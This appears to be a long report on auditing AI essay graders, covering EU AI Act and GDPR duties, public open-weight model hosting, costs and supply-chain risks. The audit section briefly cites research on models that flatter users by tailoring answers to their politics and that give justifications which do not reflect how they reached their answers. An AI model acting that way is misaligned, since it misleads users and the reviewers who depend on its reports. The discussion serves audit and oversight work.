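The Texas Education Agency announced in *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* that, starting with the December 2025 tests, people would rescore the longer essays of students one point short of the next level, without waiting for a request. This helps borderline students but would usually miss a mistake like the one in Lowell, because a false zero can put a student well below the cutoff.

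### What each level of access permits

Suppose that a language model gave the zero in Lowell. What a reviewer could find out would depend on what the school and its supplier made available:

| Access | What the reviewer can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | Compare it with the essay, or have a person mark the essay again | Where the error came from |
| Full records | Check the text the model received, the rubric, its reply and the extracted number | How the grader would treat a different essay |
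| Unlimited queries | Grade the essay again, change one feature, try many other essays | The model's internal calculations, and whether the supplier has changed the model |
| Weights | Do the same on a fixed copy, read token probabilities, study the internal calculations, train the model further | What material the model learned from |
| Training data | Look for biased material, or for essays the model had already seen | How the finished model behaves, from the data alone |

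Records can settle many cases without access to the model. If the software sent the model a blank page, the saved input will show it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a study of legal challenges to automated decisions, found that successful challengers could verify the inputs, compare their treatment with other people's, or test the system with changed inputs. A person who is told only that their risk score was 0.73 can't do any of these things.

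Weights are little use without the rest of the pipeline. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026), a study of models for electricity grids, reports that testing what a model had learned required the trained weights, the exact steps for preparing the data, and a working path from a documented case to the final output. To test a grader, an auditor would need the prompt, settings and extraction code as well as the weights. Similarly, the Houston teachers' expert saw some of the code and still couldn't reproduce a score.

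A reviewer who can query the model can run the kind of paired test already described for second-language writers. For example, the reviewer could add an essay's missing quotation marks and compare the scores of the two versions. If rescoring each version unchanged gives the same score, a rise from 4 to 6 suggests that the missing quotation marks lowered the score by two points.

Token probabilities can reveal an effect that the scores hide. Suppose that at temperature 0 both versions get a 3. For the original, the model gives the token "3" a probability of 0.95 and "4" a probability of 0.05. For the corrected version, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40. The average score, weighted by probability, has risen:

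original: 3 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.05 = 3.05

corrected: 3 × 0.60 + 4 × 0.40 = 3.40

The quotation marks did not change this student's score, but they could change the score of another student whose essay was closer to a 4. A reviewer with a copy of the weights can always read these probabilities. Some hosted services also provide them, and repeated queries at a higher temperature would give a rough estimate of them. If the grader writes an explanation before the score, the reviewer also has to compare several explanations.

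### Whether queries are enough

Researchers disagree about how much access an outside auditor needs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who can only send queries will miss too much. A limited number of queries can reveal a failure but can't prove that the system has none.

A random test can easily miss a failure as rare as the one in Massachusetts. If 0.19% of essays get a wrong score, a random sample of 100 has only about a 17% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 1,600 essays, and someone has to mark them all by hand to recognise the error.

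Casper and colleagues say that auditors with the weights can search for failures more efficiently, by using the model's internal calculations to help choose inputs. These auditors can also look for evidence that a failure is unlikely. For example, a model might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no program can tell from the model's internal calculations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could try the same test on a grader suspected of marking down second-language writers. Finding that the grader does represent a student's language background would prove less, because it might not use that information in the score.

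In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) have more confidence in testing from outside. They treat queries as the minimum for a meaningful audit and say that full access to how a developer built the model is often unnecessary. Queries test the system directly, whereas training data and source code give only indirect evidence, because the same data can produce models that behave differently. Auditors can also use the same test on different models without revealing the supplier's secrets. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't show what the developers intended or whether they worked responsibly, and that auditors may need more, such as token probabilities.

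Auditors can sometimes use past records instead of querying a system. Cen and Alur describe a New York City law that requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Auditors normally use historical data about real candidates and may use test data only when there isn't enough history. They can use a university's saved scores in the same way.

Suppliers can also help without handing over the weights. The electricity study suggests that developers of closed models run published tests themselves and release signed results in a common format. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) gives a method for checking a supplier's claim about a model's average behaviour. To support a claim to within a margin g, the supplier runs a number of evaluations proportional to 1/g², but the auditor needs only about 1/g. Ignoring constants, a margin of 0.01 means 10,000 evaluations for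 the supplier and 100 for the auditor. Checking an accuracy claim could therefore take less work, but an average can't establish whether one student's zero was right.

The two sides partly address different problems. Casper and colleagues want to find rare and dangerous failures in the most advanced systems, while Cen and Alur are mostly concerned with whether a system meets a given standard. Most disputes about grading are closer to the second problem. Well-designed pairs of essays are likely to be more useful than a study of a grader's internal calculations for finding out whether it penalises second-language writers. Access to the weights won't help if the fault lies in the surrounding software, as it may have with the "technical issue" in Massachusetts. For a school, the main advantage of having the weights is that a reviewer can run as many tests as necessary on an unchanged model without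 asking the supplier.

### Finding a cause and judging it

Even unlimited testing can't produce a valid reason for a grade. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons for accepting it. The test with the quotation marks can show that omitting them lowered the score by two points, but a person has to judge from the rubric whether it should have. In Massachusetts, an essay gets separate scores for developing ideas and for the conventions of standard English. Losing points for punctuation might be fair in the conventions score but would be hard to defend in the ideas score.

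Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem. In 2024 Casper and colleagues reported that language models' justifications tend not to match how the models reached their answers. Newer models may do better, but in the KAUST case from 2026, scores of zero came with explanations that awarded partial credit.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes information that justifies reviewing a decision from information that justifies overturning it. A near tie between two scores justifies only a review, because it shows that the model could easily have given another mark but not which mark the student deserved. The Lowell teacher's doubts also justified a review, and reading the essay against the rubric then gave grounds for changing the score.

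*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that people who contest a decision should be able to see the information the system used about them, query the model a limited number of times, submit further information, and learn whether equally good models would have decided differently. This is more than the explanation that European law may entitle them to. With the queries, a student could test an essay with and without the missing quotation marks. People could also study a public grader before it graded them, and some might learn to raise their scores without improving their work.

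The paper acknowledges that providing all this costs money and may expose a supplier's secrets. It also questions whether an institution should automate a decision at all if it can't give people what they need to contest it.

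## European Union rules for systems that grade students

A student in the European Union who disputes a machine-assisted grade can use two laws. The AI Act of 2024 requires those who build and use grading systems to document, test and monitor them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, including a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Neither law obliges a university to keep its model or to choose one with downloadable weights. Those choices still affect how easily the university can comply, and if it replaces a model, it may have to repeat part of the legal work.

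### Which systems are high-risk

Most duties in the AI Act concern high-risk systems, many of which the Act lists in Annex III. Point 3(b) of the annex covers AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes in educational institutions at all levels. These systems are included because, according to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, they may determine the course of a person's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living.

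The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit point 3(b) to assessment that counts towards a grade or qualification. Feedback that only helps students improve is not covered, so a system like the one at Bristol, which commented on drafts, would not be high-risk. The Masaryk pipeline would be high-risk if its points counted towards the course grade. The guidelines are not binding, and a court might read the law more broadly. Annex III expressly includes evaluations that steer a student's learning, but the draft leaves out software that adjusts the difficulty of course material to a student's performance. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

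Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform only minor tasks. These are narrow procedural tasks, improvements to finished human work, the detection of patterns in past decisions, and preparation for an assessment. The draft applies the exception to education as follows:

| System | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Proposes grades for tests that count towards a final evaluation | High-risk |
| Writes progress reports that the teacher also uses for grading | High-risk |
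| Corrects pronunciation for the student's own use | Not covered |
| Calculates a weighted average of existing grades | Exempt, as a procedural task |
| Checks a teacher's exam for errors and unclear wording | Exempt, as an improvement to finished work |
| Flags unusual patterns in teachers' past grading for a person to review | Exempt, as detection of patterns |

A system that scores work does more than a narrow procedural task, and the Commission says that adding a human reviewer does not make it exempt. The arrangement Kafle and colleagues recommend, in which a model proposes scores and an instructor decides, would therefore still be high-risk. A university can't avoid the rules by splitting the pipeline into harmless parts either. At Masaryk, a separate model turned screenshots into text, which might be a procedural task in isolation, but the Commission assesses components together when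 their joint output influences a decision about a person.

The exception also does not cover any system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as ability or performance. The Commission expects systems used in education to do this often. It would be risky for a university to rely on the exception if lecturers marked everything first and a model then marked it again to find discrepancies. The exempt tool in the table compares grades with earlier grading patterns, whereas this model would assess each student afresh.

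Point 3(a) of Annex III also covers systems that rank university applicants or decide who is eligible for a scholarship. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits such as unemployment support, sickness benefits or social housing. This includes systems that only recommend a decision to a case handler, rank applicants or flag claims for a fraud check. The draft treats a chatbot as high-risk if it answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular applicant, but exempts one that only retrieves facts such as the applicant's age. Point 5(a) does not cover tax remission or companies' claims for reimbursement.

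### The new dates

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date.

The new duties do not apply to a grading system already in use before December 2027 until someone significantly changes its design. Public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A public university is probably a public authority, though the Act does not define the term.

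A university that relies on this grace period could lose it by replacing the model. The recitals of the original Act (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) treat a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which excludes changes the provider planned in the system's first legal assessment. A grading system from 2026 will normally have had no such assessment, so its owner may be unable to argue that the replacement was planned.

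### One university's duties

A public university that builds its own grader for a first-year economics exam, and has a lecturer confirm every mark, is both a provider and a deployer under the Act. A provider is a body that develops a system and puts it into service, even if only for its own use, and a deployer is a body that uses a system. A university that buys finished marking software is normally only a deployer.

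Before the first exam, the university has to write technical documentation that covers the system's purpose, design, hardware and test results, and any outside model it builds on. It has to keep this for ten years. With a hosted model, the university can describe its own prompts, software and tests, but it needs the supplier to provide information about the model. Article 25(4) requires the university and the supplier to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. The 2026 amendment added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaking this rule. If the university keeps the weights, it can identify the exact file by its hash and describe the machine that runs it, but it still can't describe training data that the developer never disclosed.

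Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life, in logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system performs. It doesn't list what a grading system's logs must contain, so the university has to decide whether to include the full prompt and reply. The university's own software can write these logs whichever model it uses. With a hosted model, though, the log can identify the model only by the name the supplier returns, which the university has to trust.

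The university must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months is enough for a June exam with appeals until September, but not for a dispute over a degree two years later. The university should therefore set the period by its longest appeal deadline, while deleting personal data it no longer needs, as the GDPR requires. Logs held by a hosting company may be outside the university's control, so it should save its own copy. The Act doesn't require anyone to preserve the model, so a university could meet every retention duty and still be unable to rerun last year's grader.

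Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. It sets no minimum correlation with human markers and no limit on wrongful fails, so the university has to choose its measures and state the results in the instructions for use. The article also does not expressly require that the same answer get the same score twice, although a grader whose marks vary widely between runs would be hard to defend. The university can prevent unplanned changes by keeping the model's weights and fixing the serving stack, but if it uses a hosted model, it needs a dated version and regular tests on anchor essays to detect them.

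Human oversight depends very little on who holds the weights. Article 14 requires a design that lets the reviewer understand the system's limits, resist trusting its output too readily, and override it. The university must also assign reviewers who have the training and authority for the job. To review a mark, the lecturer needs to see the student's answer, the rubric and the model's full reply beside it. A hosted model allows this as easily as a local one.

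### When a new model needs a new assessment

Before using the grader, the university must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For education systems, the university does this itself, without an outside certifier. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with the same user.

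Under Article 3(23), a change to a system in use is a substantial modification if it was not planned for in the first conformity assessment and either affects compliance with the Act's technical requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Replacing the model to mark the same exam does not change that purpose. Whether the replacement is a substantial modification therefore depends on what the university planned and how the new model changes the results.

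In a planned replacement, the university runs Mistral Small 3.1 and names a second model in its original documentation. It tests both on 100 exam papers, each marked by two people, and sets limits for a future switch. On new papers, the second model's calibrated marks may give the wrong pass or fail result to at most 6 students in 100 and may be at most 2 points harsher towards second-language writers. In 2029 the university tests the second model again and finds 5 wrong results and a gap of 1.1 points. Because the university foresaw the change and the results are within its limits, the replacement should not count as a substantial modification. The university updates its documentation and stated accuracy, and can use the second model without repeating the assessment.

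In the unplanned case, the university uses a hosted model, and the documentation mentions no other. The supplier retires the model, and the university connects another company's model through its adapter, which may save weeks of programming. In the test, 11 of 100 results are now wrong, nearly double the stated limit. Because nobody foresaw the change and the system no longer meets its declared accuracy, the university has to correct the problem and carry out a new assessment before the grades count, and the adapter does not shorten this work.

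An unplanned replacement that passes the test is harder to classify. With only 5 wrong results, the university could argue that compliance is unaffected and that Article 3(23) therefore doesn't apply. But Recital 128 calls for a new assessment whenever a change may affect compliance, and gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. On that reading, even moving the same weights to a new server could raise the question of whether a new assessment is needed. A recital can't override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret the law.

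It is also unclear how specific a plan must be. Article 43(4) protects changes that the provider determined in advance, but only for systems that continue to learn after release. Most graders with fixed weights don't, so a planned replacement has to rely on the general definition. A plan that names a model and includes test results seems defensible, but one that allows "any later model" probably isn't, because nobody could have assessed a model that didn't exist.

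The Act also sets no numerical threshold. The *Modification Threshold Framework*, an unofficial compliance guide, suggests treating a change of more than 0.03 in AUC-ROC as a warning sign. AUC-ROC measures how well a system separates two groups, such as passes and fails. Like a correlation, it would stay the same if a new model lowered every student's score by 10 points. A university would do better to set limits on wrongful fails and average severity, using the kind of anchor test described for new versions.

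The European Commission has yet to settle who bears responsibility when several organisations supply or change a system, but it announced separate guidelines on this in the general part of its May 2026 draft. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a policy paper from a Brussels think tank, calls for clearer conditions because a modification can create duties for both the original supplier and whoever modifies the system.

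### How a user becomes the provider

A university that buys marking software takes on the provider's duties if it makes a substantial modification to the software. The university should remain a deployer if it chooses among models that the vendor offers and has assessed, but it could become the provider if it connects a model that the vendor never tested. The vendor would then no longer be the provider of that system, but would still have to hand over technical documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing.

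An institution that uses a general-purpose chatbot for grading can also become its provider, because Article 25 gives that role to whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the chatbot's supplier clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it doesn't have to help the new provider. In the draft, the Commission warns suppliers that a line in the terms of service is not enough if their advertising promotes such uses. A department should read the terms before it starts grading final exams with a chatbot subscription, because it may be taking on duties it assumed were the supplier's.

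The Act also regulates providers of general-purpose models, but a university would not become one by training an existing model on past marks. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's threshold, someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the 3,900 graded answers from KAUST averaged 2,000 tokens and the software went through them three times, training would cover about 23 million tokens. For a model originally trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is roughly one part in 400,000. The trained model could still make the grading system substantially different, so the university would need to test it like any other replacement.

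### Why an open-source licence is not an exemption

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone puts them into service as high-risk systems. Mistral-7B's Apache licence therefore doesn't exempt a grader built on it, because the high-risk classification depends on what the system does to students, not on its licence.

The Act exempts makers of open general-purpose models from preparing the technical documentation that other makers must give people who build on their models. The exemption applies if they publish the weights and information about the architecture and use, and the model does not pose what the Act calls systemic risk. This is a drawback for the university, since a closed model may come with more documentation than an open one.

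Article 25(4) also requires a written agreement with component suppliers. It exempts suppliers of most free and open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Yet anyone can download Mistral-7B without contacting Mistral AI, and the Act doesn't specify whether accepting the licence is enough or whether the university has to ask the company for an agreement. A university can reduce the risk by testing the model thoroughly and keeping the public documentation with its own, but neither step clearly satisfies the article.

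### Explaining the grade to the student

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision is based on the system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also covers decisions that a human confirms, so it could apply to the economics exam. Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is uncertain whether a student can use the right before December 2027.

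The GDPR already applies to systems that grade students. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. Students can therefore request them, whether a person or a machine graded the exam. Article 22 gives stronger rights over decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A failing grade assigned automatically in a course required for a degree could qualify, but a score on a practice quiz almost certainly would not.

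A grade may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a lecturer signs it. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court of Justice treated a credit agency's automated score as a decision in itself when a lender drew strongly on it. If a lecturer confirms 200 marks in an hour, a student could similarly argue that the model's mark was itself the decision. That argument is much weaker if the lecturer reads the answers and changes marks where necessary. How far the Court's reasoning applies to grades remains unsettled.

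The Court ruled on what people are entitled to know about such decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check found the customer's credit insufficient. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. An explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

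For a grade, such an explanation might be that defining inflation correctly in question 2 would have raised the mark from 48 to 52. The university can check this with a paired test like the one for missing quotation marks, if it has kept the weights or the hosted model is still available. The model's own account of its reasons is a poor substitute for this test, because the Court asked for the principles actually applied.

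Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets limited what it could disclose. The Houston court left such secrets protected, but the Court of Justice required a company that relies on them to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. National law can't rule out access in advance.

A university with its own copy of the weights can give such an authority the model, the prompt and the settings. A university that rents a closed model can hand over only what it has, and the authority may need the supplier's help to examine the rest. In either case, the student is entitled to an explanation they can understand, which the weights alone would not provide.

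## Public institutions that run open-weight models themselves

A university that has a model's weights still needs a machine to run them on and someone to maintain it. Few departments have both, so some public computing centres run open-weight models for many institutions. Student work then stays on public machines, but the department still depends on the centre, which decides which models to offer and when to remove them.

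### Chat AI in Göttingen

GWDG, the joint data centre of the University of Göttingen and the Max Planck Society, launched Chat AI in February 2024. The service runs open-weight models on GWDG's own machines and forwards requests for closed models to commercial providers. Germany's federal research ministry supported the work, according to *Chat AI* (2024), a paper on the design. GWDG's user guide, *Chat AI*, says that GWDG-hosted models are free for all users.

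In November 2026, GWDG's *Available Models* listed 10 open-weight chat models and 18 closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. People choose a model from a menu, and programs specify one in a single field of the request. Requests use OpenAI's format, according to GWDG's *SAIA (API Management)*, so a pipeline written for an OpenAI model can switch to GWDG's service with little more than a new address, key and model name.

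GWDG presents Chat AI as a general tool for conversation, programming and searching documents. A department could build a grader on it, but would soon reach the usage limits. The example in GWDG's instructions shows limits of 400 requests a day and 3,000 a month. At one request per student, grading an exam with 570 students, as in the first one at KAUST, would take two days. Grading six questions separately would take 3,420 requests, more than the monthly limit. For thousands of requests, GWDG recommends a batch job on its computing cluster.

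The department would also have to choose its model carefully. GWDG recommends Llama 3.1 8B as the standard model and calls it sufficient for general conversation. On the KAUST exam, this model had the largest error of the five that Habibullah and colleagues later trained.

GWDG replaces its models quickly. A GWDG list from some time between July 2025 and February 2026 has 16 open-weight chat models, of which only Llama 3.1 8B was still available in November 2026. The February slides of GWDG's *Chat AI Community Meeting* (2026) list eight new models, seven of which were gone by November. GWDG also holds a vote on models before its monthly meetings, so a department could lose the model it uses for grading because other users want a newer one.

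The department can still download a removed model's weights and run them as a batch job on the same cluster. This is probably the best arrangement for a department without a server, since it combines public hardware with a pinned version. But someone has to save the weights and a working copy of the software in advance. GWDG doesn't store prompts or replies, which protects students' privacy but means the department must also keep its own records for reviewers to check.

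Access to the closed models is less certain because GWDG has to pay for them. GWDG's *Changes to Chat AI Model Availability* cites a limited budget as the reason for restricting OpenAI's models to users in Lower Saxony and members of Max Planck institutes. In 2026 GWDG announced that it would switch off Claude Opus 4.6 because of rising demand and costs, according to KISSKI's *Recent News* (2026). Anthropic still offered that model to its own customers in November. A department that reaches a hosted model through an intermediary can therefore lose access before the developer retires the model.

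### Shared services in Switzerland

EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, runs open-weight models on its research computing platform. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used this service to test models on 235 questions proposed by students in a graduate course. Most of the questions were easy for people but hard for AI. Among the open-weight models, GLM-5.2 did best on the text questions, answering 73.8% correctly at a cost of $1.09 per 100 questions. The best closed models got about 84%.

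Santelmo and colleagues marked the answers with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a closed hosted model they chose for its balance of quality, speed and cost. It agreed with human markers on 96.6% of text answers and 90.9% of images. The answers came from AI models and were each simply right or wrong, so the result is little evidence of how well it would mark essays. Their choice shows that researchers with access to a public service may still prefer a commercial grader.

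The Swiss AI Initiative, which developed the fully open model Apertus, runs a service that gives several universities and outside partners access to models. In *Reflection on Building Swiss AI Serving*, Yao reports over 60 available models and 16 million requests in a year. The partners include the Federal Tribunal, Switzerland's highest court, but its access doesn't mean that judges use the models to decide cases.

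The Swiss national supercomputing centre, CSCS, grants access to its own service by project. A sample reply in its documentation includes a field that identifies the serving software and its version. If a grading pipeline saved this field, a reviewer could see whether the software had changed between the first grading and a regrade.

Public institutions may drop a model even if it is fully open. GWDG, for example, had added the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus by February 2026 but no longer listed it in November.

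### Updates during the semester break

The University of Mainz plans to change its models once a semester, during the break, and to announce each change in advance. In August 2026 it advised users to finish experiments already in progress before it retired the old models in October. The university's notice, *University's AI Chat Models Updated* (2026), also assures users that the switch will bring no fundamental changes and that saved prompts will normally still work.

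That assurance is reasonable for conversation but unsafe for grading. The timing means that all the students in a semester can get the same grader, but a student who receives a grade in September and appeals in November would find the old model gone.

RWTH Aachen removed Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.2 from its service for employees in April (RWTH Aachen, 2026). Mistral Small 3.2 was the version that gave nearly all research proposals the same score, so a department using it to score proposals would have been better off without it, but one that used it successfully on code would have had to find and test another grader.

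The operators also leave legal compliance to their users. The University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU) considers its service exempt from the AI Act because it is scientific research, according to FAU's *Request LLM API key & documentation*. The university supplies the open-weight models as is and makes users solely responsible for classifying the risk of what they build. Grading an exam is not research, so a department that builds a grader on such a service should expect to take on the provider's duties under the Act.

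### What a machine has to replace

Whether a department saves money by running its own model depends on how much it grades. On a per-use service, one paper costs

c = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

where the prices are per million tokens. Suppose the rubric, instructions and essay come to 3,000 tokens. A short explanation and a score might add 500 tokens of output, while a model that reasons at length first might produce 5,000, close to GLM-5.2's average in the EPFL test.

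Both public and commercial services publish such prices, including the University of Tartu in *OpenAI-compatible LLM API with access to chat, transcription, and embedding models*, Scaleway in *Model-as-a-service Pricing*, and the cloud companies Exoscale and Safe Swiss Cloud in their price lists.

| Service and model | Price per million tokens, input / output | 1,000 papers, short replies | 1,000 papers, long replies |
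|---|---|---|---|
| University of Tartu, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | €0.30 / €1.20 | €1.50 | €6.90 |
| Scaleway, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | €0.60 / €1.80 | €2.70 | €10.80 |
| Exoscale, Qwen3.8-27B | €0.40 / €2.40 | €2.40 | €13.20 |
| Safe Swiss Cloud, Apertus 70B | €0.712 / €2.553 | €3.41 | €14.90 |

Safe Swiss Cloud charges foreign customers at least €100 a month, which would cover about 29,000 papers with short replies. Exoscale's prices are tentative, and it doesn't guarantee that the service will be available. Scaleway halves its prices for requests sent as a batch, which suits a department that can wait overnight.

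A machine that costs F a month breaks even at F/c papers a month, where c is the hosted price per paper. The next table compares three arrangements with Exoscale's price for Qwen3.8-27B. The machine and staff costs are assumed round numbers that exclude electricity, and a department should replace them with its own quotes.

| Arrangement | Assumed cost per month | Break-even, short replies | Break-even, long replies |
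|---|---|---|---|
| A €6,000 workstation, used for four years | €125 | 52,000 papers | 9,500 papers |
| The same, with €500 of a technician's time | €625 | 260,000 papers | 47,000 papers |
| A graphics card rented day and night at €2 an hour | €1,460 | 608,000 papers | 111,000 papers |

Counting the technician's pay and assuming short replies, the workstation would have to grade a paper every ten seconds, day and night, to match the service's cost per paper, and no department grades that much. It would also probably have to store the weights at about 4 bits each, so its scores might differ from those of the hosted copy.

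Renting a card only while grading is much cheaper. If each paper takes 15 seconds, grading 570 papers takes about two and a half hours and costs less than €5. The per-use service would charge about €1.40. Either amount is negligible for a university, but someone still has to set up the card, load the right weights and check the results.

Pooling the work doesn't obviously change the conclusion. Yao's service processed 14 billion tokens in a year. At Scaleway's prices for GLM-5.3, a larger model, that many tokens would cost between €25,000 and €77,000, depending on how many were output tokens. Even the upper figure is probably less than the cost of one engineer in Switzerland. EPFL's *Operational and unit costs for Research Computing Plateform (RCP)* (2024) lists the equivalent of 5.2 full-time staff for the whole platform, which does much more than run language models. A public service can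 be worth the cost for data protection and control over versions, but it is hard to justify as a way to save money on grading.

### What an institution still depends on

Users of a public centre have to wait when it runs short of graphics cards. In April 2026, GWDG told users that it could not quickly provide the newest models because it was working on performance and reliability. It also planned to count each institution's tokens and set limits.

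The developer of an open-weight model decides whether to release another version. An article in Lawfare reports that Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, in June 2026. The city can keep using that model whatever Alibaba does, but to keep up with later progress it would need a new base model or the means to train one.

GLM-5.2's MIT licence is about as permissive as Mistral-7B's licence, but some other developers attach conditions, so a university should save a copy of the licence with the weights.

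Another article in Lawfare compares China's free models to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to enter foreign telephone networks. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power. The article argues that free weights are useless without the technology around them, which a country may end up buying from the same suppliers. This is a serious concern for a national network of data centres, but it matters less for a small grader that runs on an ordinary graphics card with free software such as vLLM.

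The adapter is also a dependency, and an easy one to forget. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two altered versions (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) of LiteLLM, a widely used adapter, to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that these versions contained code that searched for passwords and access keys and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own.

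PyPI blocked the altered versions after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, which it used to scan its software for security problems. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives the same cause and adds that the malicious code ran as soon as a program loaded any part of the package.

An adapter is an attractive target because it may hold the keys to every model supplier an institution uses. On a grading server, the stolen passwords could also have given the attackers access to student records. The attack affected people who installed or updated LiteLLM that day without specifying a version. It did not affect LiteLLM's official ready-made installation, because that used fixed versions of its components. A department that pins its software versions so that it can reproduce scores gets some protection from such attacks, but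 it must still test and install security fixes.

### Rules for public buyers

American federal policy encourages replaceable models. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memo M-25-22, which tells agencies to guard against depending on one supplier when they buy AI. It points them to contract terms on moving data and models elsewhere, licensing, and transparent pricing.

A contract clause that GSA, the government's purchasing agency, proposed in 2026 could work against this aim. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies objected even to the revised draft. The clause would require contractors to pass some duties on to the model's developer. The developer of an open-weight model may have no relationship with the government and never receive its data. Nvidia argued that such developers couldn't meet the terms,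 so the clause would exclude their models from government contracts.

Palantir objected to the other possible reading, which would make a company responsible for how other developers' models behave when it offers them on its platform. A trade coalition added that contractors can't guarantee the neutrality of a model they only operate.

GSA's approach has some merit. The agency wants to safeguard government data and keep models unbiased, and an office that buys a faulty system needs someone to hold to account, which publishing the weights doesn't provide. But the companies are right that a duty is useless if it falls on someone who can't carry it out. For a grader, it would make more sense to hold the contractor responsible for what it controls: the choice of model, the tests on marked work, the serving stack and the records. As of August 2026, the clause was still a proposal, and Palantir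 had asked GSA to withdraw it.

### Whether to restrict open weights

On 16 October 2026 China's government published draft export controls on 40 technologies, including 23 in AI. The controls could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities, according to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

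AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access over the internet. A foreign university could therefore still rent such a model but might lose the ability to keep a copy, which is the main advantage of open weights for regrading and audits.

Chinese companies made eight of GWDG's ten open-weight chat models. The largest of these, Qwen 3.5, has 397 billion parameters, about a fifth of the proposed limit. The size rule would therefore not affect models like those in current use, but the effect of the capabilities rule is harder to predict.

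Observers disagree about what the draft means. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats it as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights. A Straits Times columnist, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thinks that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. Either reading gives a university reason to download the models it relies on while they are available.

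The argument for restricting open-weight releases is that they are hard to undo. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and thinks export controls can work only at certain points. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that if a government misjudges a model's dangers before release, people anywhere can adapt it for cyberattacks or biological design.

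Over 230 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, defended open models in a July letter (Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). They argued that open models prevent dependence on one provider, and that closed models are not inherently safe because they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, but their concern about undetected failures is valid for grading. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open models, citing benefits that include lower costs (Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

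The two sides disagree less about the kind of model a grader needs. After reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic said it had never advocated banning open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing the degree of openness on a risk assessment. A small model that marks essays should pass most such assessments.

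A ban on use would harm institutions more than a ban on exports. Export controls stop new downloads but leave existing copies running. A rule against using Chinese models could force a university to switch off a copy it already has, much as the federal order on Anthropic applied to government machines.

### The same mistake at every university

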